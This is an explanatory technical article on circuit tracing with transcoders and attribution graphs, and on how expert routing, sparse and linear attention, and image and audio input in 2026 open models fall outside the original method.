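# Circuit tracing in models with expert routing, long-context attention, recurrent memory and image or audio input

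## How does circuit tracing turn a model's computation into a graph?

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining one output of a language model as a chain of smaller steps inside the model. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain the internal computations of neural networks in terms people can follow. The method replaces the parts of a model that are hardest to interpret with a sparse network whose units often have a recognisable meaning, then draws a graph of how those units affect one another and, in the end, the model's next word.

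Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic set out the method in its present form in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had done much of the groundwork on smaller open models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024).

### The parts of a transformer

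Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two sublayers, and each sublayer adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Dunefsky and colleagues write the two steps for token $t$ at layer $l$ as

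$$x_{mid}^{(l,t)} = x_{pre}^{(l,t)} + \sum_h \mathrm{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{pre}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{mid}^{(l,t)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{mid}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

The attention sublayer, $\mathrm{attn}$, moves information between tokens using several heads $h$. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, known as the attention pattern, and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward sublayer, $\mathrm{MLP}$ (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token separately. It maps the token's vector to a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to them and maps the result back. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. Before each sublayer, the model rescales the vector by dividing it by a measure of its size, the normalisation denominator. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream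 into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

Neurons are hard to use as units of explanation because most are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. Sparse autoencoders were an early answer to this problem. These networks re-express a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, and the directions tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. Such directions are examples of features, the term for the units of any sparse dictionary.

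Dunefsky and colleagues pointed out that sparse autoencoders describe the vectors before and after a feed-forward layer but not the layer's own computation. Each feature direction is typically a dense mixture of neurons, and each neuron has its own nonlinearity, so the measured effect of an earlier feature on a later one changes with the input. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another to test its causal effect, and its results also depend on the input. Suppose patching on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. We still wouldn't know whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether the Polish feature would activate it in another sentence.

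### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

where $x$ is the input to the feed-forward layer and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. Every feature has an encoder vector, a row of $W_{enc}$, which determines how strongly the feature responds to a given input, and a decoder vector, a column of $W_{dec}$, which the transcoder scales by the activation and adds to the output. Training minimises

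$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term penalises poor imitation of the layer, and the right-hand term penalises total activation, which pushes most features to zero on any one token. The dictionary is far wider than the residual stream, often by a factor of 32 or more, so separate concepts need not share a feature.

With transcoders, the effect of one feature on a later one, along the residual stream at the same token, splits into two factors: the earlier feature's activation, and the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt, because the dot product is fixed by the trained weights. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by working out what individual features in GPT-2 small respond to without reading any of the text that activates them. For one feature, the connections pointed to semicolons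 preceded by surnames and years, so they guessed that it fires on semicolons inside academic citations. The activating examples confirmed the guess. They also rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 sparse-autoencoder features from the same model without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, a small difference.

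Ameisen and colleagues changed the design so that a feature could span layers. Features in a cross-layer transcoder read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. The predicted output of feed-forward layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}, \qquad a^{\ell'} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell'}x^{\ell'}\big)$$

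JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. The number before this step is the feature's pre-activation. The loss adds the squared errors $\|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2$ over all layers to a sparsity penalty,

$$\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

which levels off for large activations, so a feature that is already strongly active costs little more for being stronger still. The constants $\lambda$ and $c$ set the strength and shape of the penalty.

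Cross-layer transcoders span layers because transformers often repeat the same computation in several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next. The cross-layer version reduced them all to features in the first layer. Shorter graphs are easier to read, but for a model with L layers, a cross-layer transcoder has roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders. It can also misrepresent the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a Boolean toy model with a known circuit, cross-layer transcoders could rewrite a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the right output but did not match how the model computed it. Ameisen and colleagues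 had themselves warned that the collapsed Copenhagen chain could be unfaithful in this way.

### From replacement model to local replacement model

The trained transcoder then replaces the model's feed-forward layers. In this replacement model, attention works as before, but transcoder features produce the output of every feed-forward layer. Small errors in early layers feed into later ones, where the transcoder receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, and the errors grow.

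Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 300,000 to 10 million features on the 18-layer model and of 300,000 to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. The largest for Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active. The 18-layer replacement model with 10 million features had the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives about 50% for this kind of full replacement.

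Half is too low for a stand-in that is meant to explain the original. The authors therefore build a second object, the local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the construction in a form that is easy to follow:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record each feed-forward output, each attention pattern and each normalisation denominator.
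2. Replace each feed-forward layer by the transcoder's reconstruction plus an error term, which is the difference between the true output and the reconstruction on this prompt.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators, that is, hold them at the recorded values so that attribution passes through them linearly.

The local replacement model reproduces the original exactly, at every layer and in its final logits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that even a useless transcoder would produce this match, because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder misses. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and becomes less accurate further away. The transcoder is better when the error terms account for less of the computation.

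### The attribution graph

An attribution graph is a picture of the local replacement model at work on its prompt. It has four kinds of node: the token embeddings, the features active at each token position, the error terms (one for each layer and position) and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

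where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two. The virtual weight adds up every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. Some routes run straight along the residual stream. Others pass through attention heads, each of which multiplies the signal by a fixed matrix and by the frozen attention weight between the two tokens. In practice the software gets all the edges into a target from one backward pass through the model, with gradients stopped at the nonlinear parts.

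Three decisions make these effects linear:

- Transcoder features stand in for the feed-forward layers, so no path between two features has to cross the layers' own neurons. (Mixture-of-experts layers, which run only a few of many feed-forward networks on each token, complicate this substitution.)
- The attention patterns are frozen, so a head becomes a fixed weighted sum.
- The normalisation denominators are frozen, so rescaling becomes multiplication by a constant.

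The only nonlinearity left is the activation function of each feature.

A feature's pre-activation equals the sum of its incoming edges. The pre-activation is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the residual stream at its position. The residual stream there is a sum of contributions from embeddings, earlier features and error terms, each of which has passed through fixed linear maps. The dot product therefore splits into one term per contribution, and each term is an edge. Ameisen and colleagues leave bias terms out of their transcoder. A transcoder that has them, such as that of Dunefsky and colleagues, adds a constant to the total.

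Take a feature with a threshold of 0.5 and two active sources. One source has activation 2.0 and virtual weight 0.6, the other activation 1.5 and virtual weight −0.4, and an error term contributes 0.3. The edges are

$$2.0 \times 0.6 = 1.2, \qquad 1.5 \times (-0.4) = -0.6, \qquad 0.3$$

and they sum to 0.9. This exceeds 0.5, so the feature is active, with an activation of 0.9. If the activation of the first source fell to 1.0, its edge would shrink to 0.6 and the sum to 0.3. The feature would then switch off altogether, and everything downstream of it would lose its contribution. The edges are an exact account of what happened on the prompt, but they give no warning of how near the feature was to its threshold.

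A full graph is too large to read. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. In the example above, the three inputs get shares of 57%, 29% and 14%. If $\hat A$ is the matrix of these shares, then

$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \dots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I$$

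gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. Pruning keeps the smallest set of nodes that accounts for 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. One of the acronym prompts of Ameisen and colleagues kept 55 nodes at the 80% setting and 236 at 95%. Because the shares ignore sign, an input that suppresses a feature counts for as much as one that drives it.

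People then inspect the texts that activate each surviving feature, label the feature, and group features with similar roles into supernodes. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation, give an example from Gemma-2, a 2-billion-parameter open model from Google. For the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from Dallas through a group of Texas features to Austin. Hanna and Ameisen report that computing a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one, when they limit attribution to the 7,500 most influential features.

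### Scoring a transcoder and its graphs

Two kinds of number recur in this literature. Explained variance measures the dictionary by itself: how much of the variation in a layer's output the transcoder reproduces. Papers often report its complement, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU),

$$\mathrm{FVU}^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^{\ell}-\hat y^{\ell}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^{\ell}-\bar y^{\ell}\|^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}^{\ell}$$

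where $\bar y^{\ell}$ is the layer's average output. A transcoder that always predicted the average would explain nothing.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens, $\sum_{e} B_{t,e}$ over all embeddings $e$, with $t$ the output logit. Error terms have no incoming edges, so every path traced backwards from the output ends at either a token or an error term. A score of 1 would mean that features account for every path from prompt to output. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages, over the nodes that matter to the output, the share of each node's direct input that does not come from error terms. The feature in the worked example gets 86% of its direct input from other features and 14% from error terms.

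*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder for the open model Qwen3-8B. It keeps the 360 strongest features per token across all 36 layers, with no fixed number per layer, and leaves 27.07% of the variance unexplained. Averaged over 100 prompts, its graphs have a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902. On average, then, nearly two fifths of the influence on the output still begins at error terms. The middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct. In a version limited to ten features per layer, the unexplained share exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19.

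Better reconstruction does not guarantee a better graph. In the same comparison, a JumpReLU transcoder had a higher fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) than the fixed-budget one (32.17% against 27.64%) but also a higher replacement score (0.589 against 0.577). Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher score to its larger number of active features, 452 per token, which gives influence more routes through the graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar mismatch on GPT-2 in a 2025 joint review. Fine-tuning a transcoder to make the whole replacement model predict more like the original reduced the divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also reduced the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. Because a replacement model can have a high replacement score and still predict badly by itself, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats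 FVU and the replacement score as measures of reconstruction, separate from tests of the whole replacement model such as next-token agreement.

### What the graph leaves out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information a head carried from one token to another, but not why the head gave that token its weight. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally". It does not show that attention picks out that token because the word before it was "Aunt", which matches the current word. The graph explains even less for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. It traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but does not show how the model arrived at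 1945. Ameisen and colleagues say that their graphs are "essentially useless" in many such cases, and later researchers have extended the graphs to attention patterns.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, so a feature that mattered because something suppressed it is absent. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this when studying hallucination, where features for known entities switch off a "can't answer" feature. When the transcoder works poorly on a prompt, error terms make up much of the graph. In the graph of an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and nobody could trace where the model's refusal began.

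### Testing a graph by perturbation

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model may work differently, so researchers test the graph by intervening on the original. They change a feature's activation, decode the changed value, insert the result into the original model's feed-forward outputs and see whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. On the Dallas prompt, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features, which they had found on a matching prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 0.30. This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital.

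The factors of −4 and 10 are typical, and they are a reason for some caution. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well past zero to change an output, which they attribute to features capturing only part of each mechanism. The experiment also doesn't test all edges equally. Because it holds attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, the direct effect of one feature on another is the same linear calculation in both and will almost certainly match the graph's prediction. The informative test is whether the graph correctly predicts effects two or more steps away. Effects that run through a change in attention cannot appear at all.

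To test the graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of the ablation. They also applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original model. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies compounded over further layers, and the size of the effects diverged more than their direction. The graphs therefore predict a feature's effects fairly well a few layers later but poorly many layers later.

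Better reconstruction alone may not close that gap. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, used small problems based on the absolute-value function, which two ReLU neurons compute exactly, to show that a transcoder can match a layer's outputs and still use a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function from the model's, and that the difference would appear only on unfamiliar inputs.

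## Which features of today's large models lie outside the original method?

The method of Ameisen and colleagues makes three assumptions about the model. Each layer has a single feed-forward network, which a transcoder can learn to imitate. Each attention head has a pattern over earlier tokens, which researchers can record and hold fixed. The input is text, so every starting node of the graph stands for a word or part of a word. Most of the leading open models of 2026 break at least one of these assumptions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, breaks all three.

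Developers describe these features in technical reports and in model cards, the data sheets that accompany a model's weights. Google DeepMind has published a card for its Gemma 4 family, and the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives further detail. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF* reproduces the card of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, released in July, also has a card, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* compares that model with K3.1 Pro, whose weights followed in November. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) is the technical report on a recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

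| Feature | Example and numbers | Source | Part of the recipe it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert routing: each token runs through a few of many feed-forward networks | Gemma 4 26B-A4B: 128 experts in a layer, 8 chosen per token, plus 1 shared expert that always runs | Google DeepMind | The layer that the transcoder replaces |
| Sliding-window attention: a token attends only to recent tokens | Gemma 4 26B-A4B: the last 1,024 tokens, in five of every six layers | Google DeepMind; *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | The frozen attention pattern |
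| Sparse attention: a token attends to a selection of earlier tokens | Kimi K3.1 Pro: up to 2,048 positions, in 24 of 93 layers | Raschka | The frozen attention pattern |
| Linear attention: a memory of fixed size stands in for comparisons between tokens | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: 30 of 40 layers | Unsloth | The frozen attention pattern, which these layers lack |
| Image input | Gemma 4 26B-A4B: up to 1,120 tokens for one image | Google DeepMind | The token nodes at the graph's input |
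| Audio input | Gemma 4 12B: one vector for every 40 milliseconds of sound | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | The token nodes at the graph's input |

### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, a small component called the router picks which feed-forward networks, called experts, run on each token. Developers use this design to make a model larger without making it proportionally slower. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion on any one token, and according to Google DeepMind's model card, it runs at close to the speed of a 4-billion-parameter model.

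Nearly all the strongest open models now use expert routing. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists leading open models as of June 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Eleven of the thirteen open models listed use expert routing, and the other two are Google's dense models, in which every parameter acts on every token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, and Qwen 3.5 uses 17 billion of its 397 billion.

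The number of experts varies widely. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, studied six open MoE models, ranging from 32 experts per layer in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 128. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts and uses 8 routed experts and 1 shared expert per token, according to NVIDIA's *qwen3.6 35b a3b* (2026). Kimi K3 has 896, of which each token uses 16, plus 2 shared experts, and all but one of its 93 layers are MoE layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports only minor changes to the expert design of DeepSeek's previous generation, and V4.1-Flash still combines shared experts with many small routed ones.

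A transcoder was designed to imitate a single network, but a layer with expert routing can apply different networks to different tokens. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 128, so two tokens in the same Gemma layer may have only the shared expert in common. In Kimi K3, each expert has 3,072 hidden units. One layer's routed experts contain about 2.75 million neurons in total, and a single token uses about 49,000 of them. K3's experts also work on a compressed version of the token's vector, with 3,584 numbers instead of 7,168.

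Size is a problem even without routing. A cross-layer transcoder for Kimi K3 with a dictionary 32 times as wide as the model's 7,168-dimensional vectors would have about 229,000 features per layer. Over 93 layers, its decoders would have roughly 7.2 trillion parameters, about two and a half times as many as the model. The decoders of ordinary per-layer transcoders of the same width would have about 150 billion. Ameisen and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and that the rest of their procedure also works with per-layer transcoders or the model's own neurons.

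Most publicly available transcoders were trained on older models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* evaluates 13 of them, all trained on Gemma, Qwen or Llama models. One of its tests covers eight transcoders for models from Gemma 2 and 3, Qwen 3, and Llama 3.1 and 3.2, all older than the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 models in the table. Researchers who want to trace a current model usually have to train a dictionary for it first.

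### Attention variants and recurrent memory

Ordinary attention requires a lot of computation on long prompts. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports a context window of around one million tokens for that model, and Gemma 4's larger versions accept up to 256,000. Developers have found several ways to reduce the computation, and some fit the original tracing method better than others.

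Sliding-window attention fits the original method easily, because a token's weight on anything outside the window is zero and a frozen attention pattern can contain zeros. Gemma 4 alternates five sliding-window layers with one global layer, which can attend to the whole prompt, and the last layer is always global. In most Gemma 4 models, the global layers also save memory by using the same vectors as keys, which determine where attention goes, and as values, which carry the information it moves. This should also fit the method, since a head is still linear once researchers have frozen its attention pattern and any normalisation.

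Sparse attention adds a selection step before the attention pattern is computed. In Kimi K3, 24 layers attend over the entire prompt. In K3.1 Pro, a learned component called an indexer first picks up to 2,048 positions for each token, and the head then computes weights over only those positions. Circuit tracing freezes the attention pattern, so the graph cannot explain either step, including why the indexer left out a token that might have mattered.

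DeepSeek-V4 combines two attention methods, Compressed Sparse Attention and Heavily Compressed Attention, to handle long prompts. V4.1-Flash introduces a second version of Compressed Sparse Attention, in which layers share stored keys and values and reuse the positions other layers selected. It also divides the model into an encoder and a decoder, and most prompt tokens skip the full decoder computation, so the model uses 8 billion parameters per token while reading a prompt and 16 billion while writing an answer. A standard attribution graph allows for active features at every layer and token position, but in this model many token positions never go through all the layers.

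Linear attention departs furthest from the original method. A linear-attention layer carries information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, so there is no pattern over tokens to record and freeze. Models that mix these layers with ordinary attention are called hybrid models, and in two of the best-known hybrids about three quarters of the layers are linear. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B repeats a block of three linear-attention layers (Gated DeltaNet) followed by one layer of gated attention. Kimi K3 uses Moonshot's own version, Kimi Delta Attention, in 69 of its 93 layers. Raschka also lists it in GLM-5.3-Flash, alongside two other attention types.

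K3.1 Pro kept K3's 69 linear layers and changed the other 24. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that adapts a model to particular tasks after it has learned from general data. For circuit tracing, the two models differ more than their names suggest, because both the weights and the attention in those 24 layers have changed. A transcoder trained on July's K3 might reconstruct November's K3.1 Pro poorly, so researchers should measure its accuracy on the new model before relying on it.

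Long prompts also make graphs larger. The largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary has 235 active features per token, so a million-token prompt would produce about 235 million feature nodes before pruning, and many times that number of edges.

### Images and sound

Every Gemma 4 model accepts images, and the E2B, E4B and 12B versions also accept audio. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Kimi K3 accept text, images and video, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash accepts text and images. A reader can easily recognise the node for a text token, but an image enters the model as a series of vectors that match no entry in the vocabulary.

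In most of these models, a separate encoder network processes the image first. The encoder in Gemma 4 26B-A4B has about 550 million parameters and the one in Kimi K3 has 401 million. A graph that starts at the language model's input leaves out the encoder's computation. Users of Gemma 4 can choose a budget of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens per image, so the same picture could give a graph with 70 image nodes or 1,120.

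Gemma 4 12B has no such encoder. It cuts an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels, turns each patch into a vector with a single matrix multiplication, and adds information about the patch's position. It cuts sound into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 numbers each and projects them directly into the space of token embeddings, so the maximum recording of 30 seconds gives 750 input vectors. This design is the easiest of the group to trace back to the raw input, because the input gets very little processing before the first layer of the language model.

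Input type and routing also interact. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash balances the load on its experts separately for image tokens and text tokens, so a graph for a prompt containing both must account for image input and expert routing, neither of which the original method covers.

In the original graph, text tokens enter only at the bottom of the model, but the two smallest Gemma 4 models also give each layer its own small embedding of every token. In E2B these extra embeddings take up 2.34 billion parameters, more than the 1.87 billion in the main layers. A faithful graph of such a model would need an edge from each token into every layer, as well as the starting node at the bottom.

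### Changes to the residual stream

A less discussed change is to the residual stream. The edges of an attribution graph are valid only if each layer simply adds its output to that stream. DeepSeek-V4 replaces the usual residual connections with Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections, which Raschka describes as widening the residual path. GLM-5.3-Flash has four parallel streams of this kind.

Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals, which connect layers with weights based on attention scores. Raschka reports that they consistently improve performance slightly, while adding about 4% to training cost and 2% to inference cost. Because the weights depend on the input, they add another nonlinear step between features. Freezing these weights too seems like the natural fix, but the graph would then show that a layer drew heavily on an earlier one without showing why.

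### Closed models

The companies that sell the strongest closed models publish much less about how those models are built. The Arena list in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* includes one closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which ranked first, but leaves its type and parameter counts blank. Ye and colleagues note that the ten highest-ranked models on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis all use expert routing, but they count only models with disclosed architectures. OpenAI and Google have both released open models with expert routing, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, but these are weak evidence about the architectures of the companies' closed models.

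Image input is easier to establish without access to a model's internals. Moonshot AI's card for Kimi K3 compares it with closed models on MMMU-Pro, a test built on questions about images. Without tools, Claude Fable 5 scored 81.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0. Both models therefore accept images, which have no node in the original graph.

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, and a companion paper examined a range of its behaviours. The method has no step for a router, a recurrent memory or an image patch. If Haiku does have expert layers, the transcoder learned to imitate each one as though it were a single network, and the graph would not show a change in which experts ran. The Haiku results are good evidence that the method can scale to a commercial model on text prompts, but they do not show how to trace a model with the features in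 the table.

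## What does expert routing do to an attribution graph?

From the outside, a mixture-of-experts layer looks like an ordinary feed-forward layer: it reads a token's normalised vector and adds one vector to the residual stream. The difference lies in how it computes the vector it adds. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, write out the most common design. For an input $x$, the router gives each of $N$ experts a score, which is the dot product of $x$ with a weight vector $g_n$ belonging to that expert. It keeps the set $J$ of the $k$ highest-scoring experts and turns their scores into gate weights with a softmax, a function that makes numbers positive and makes them sum to one. The layer's output $y$ is the sum of the selected experts' outputs, each multiplied by its gate weight:

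$$s_n = g_n\cdot x, \qquad J = \text{top-}k(s_1,\dots,s_N), \qquad r_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i\in J}e^{s_i}}, \qquad y = \sum_{j\in J} r_j\,E_j(x)$$

A model with a shared expert adds that expert's output on every token. Each expert $E_j$ is a small feed-forward network, usually of the form

$$E_j(x) = W^{down}_j\big[\sigma(W^{gate}_j x)\odot (W^{up}_j x)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is an activation function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Designs vary. Some routers use a small network instead of a single dot product, and Gemma 4 rescales the experts' outputs and normalises their weighted sum, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026).

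### Three nonlinearities in one layer

The steps between nodes in an attribution graph must be linear, but a layer with expert routing has three nonlinear steps: the activation function inside each expert, the gate weight, and the selection of experts. Dense feed-forward layers also have activation functions, and transcoders are designed to get around them.

The gate weight adds a multiplication. Both $r_j$ and $E_j$ change with $x$, so their product is nonlinear even if the expert itself is linear. A small change $dx$ in the input alters the routed output through the gate weights by

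$$\sum_{j\in J} r_j\,(g_j\cdot dx)\,\big(E_j(x)-y\big)$$

so an expert whose score rises pulls the layer's output towards its own. Suppose two selected experts output 4 and −2 and have equal scores. Each has a gate weight of 0.5, and the layer outputs 1. If an earlier feature raises the score of the expert that outputs 4 by one point and changes nothing else, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27 and the output rises to 2.39.

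The output varies smoothly with $x$ while the same experts run, but it can jump when an unselected expert's score passes that of a selected one and the two swap places. Their scores are equal at the swap, so the new expert enters with the full gate weight of the expert it displaces. Suppose a router keeps two of three experts, whose scores are 2, 1 and 0.99. The gate weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and as soon as the lowest score passes 1, its expert takes over the whole 0.27. The jump equals that weight times the difference between the two experts' outputs. In a layer that runs eight experts, the smallest gate weight is at most one eighth, which limits the size of the jump from any single switch. But switches can happen in many ways, because a selection of 8 from 128 experts lasts only as long as each of the 8 outscores each of the other 120, which makes 960 comparisons.

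The choice of experts affects a model's predictions far more than their weights do. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports a test on Gemma 4 26B-A4B that measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Giving the eight selected experts equal weights raised perplexity by 34.4%, whereas running eight random experts raised it by 2,436%. The second figure overstates the effect of an ordinary expert switch, which brings in a close runner-up rather than a random expert.

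### The jump in a two-expert example

A layer whose input is a single number $x$ is enough to show the problem. Expert 1 has score $x$ and outputs $2x$. Expert 2 has score $1-x$ and outputs $-x$. Only the expert with the higher score runs, with a gate weight of 1, so the layer switches from expert 2 to expert 1 as $x$ rises past 0.5. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) use the same routing rule in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* to simplify their proofs.

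| Input $x$ | Scores of experts 1 and 2 | Expert that runs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Just above 0.5 | Nearly equal | 1 | 1.0 |
| Just below 0.5 | Nearly equal | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 2 | −0.4 |

Moving $x$ from 0.6 to 0.4 changes the output from 1.2 to −0.4, a fall of 1.6. If a researcher freezes the routing, expert 1 keeps running and the output at $x = 0.4$ is 0.8. The predicted fall is therefore 0.4, a quarter of the real one.

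Integrating the derivative along the path gives a worse estimate. From 0.6 to 0.5 the slope is 2, so the output falls by 0.2. From 0.5 to 0.4 the slope is −1, so the output rises by 0.1. The total is a fall of 0.1, which leaves out the drop of 1.5, from 1.0 to −0.5, at the boundary, where the derivative doesn't exist.

Xu and colleagues prove the general version of this. They consider a score $f$, such as the gap between the logits of two answers, and let $t$ run from 0 to 1 as they gradually replace the output of one expert with that of another. If the model's later expert choices switch at finitely many points $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m$, then

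$$f(1)-f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[f(\tau_j^+)-f(\tau_j^-)\big]$$

where each bracket is the value just after a switch minus the value just before it. The proof adds up the change over each smooth stretch, and what remains is the jumps. (It assumes that the first and second derivatives are bounded on each stretch and that no switch falls at an endpoint.) In the example, the integral is −0.1 and the single jump is −1.5.

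Taking more samples of the derivative does not recover the jump. With five evenly spaced samples, starting at 0.6, the estimated change is −0.16, and with finer sampling it converges on −0.1. Second derivatives add nothing here because the output is linear on each side of the boundary. More generally, Xu and colleagues show that the second-order correction shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, and the estimate converges on the integral alone.

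Switching experts does not always cause a jump. If expert 2 output $2-2x$ instead, both experts would output 1 at the boundary. Moving $x$ from 0.6 to 0.4 would then leave the output at 1.2, and integrating the derivative along the path would correctly give zero change. Frozen routing would still predict a fall of 0.4, because it keeps expert 1's slope after expert 2 has taken over. Integrating along the path therefore misses only jumps, while frozen routing also misses changes of slope.

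### Why the graph is still exact on its own prompt

None of this affects the arithmetic of a graph drawn at $x = 0.6$. Expert 1 ran, its weight on the input is 2, and the edge from the input to the output is $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, which is the layer's output. Expert 2 did not run, so it can be left out without changing the sum. The same holds in a full-size model. For a single prompt, the selected experts and their gate weights are recorded, and the edges that pass through them add up to the layer's output. If transcoder features stand in for the layer, the error terms make up any difference.

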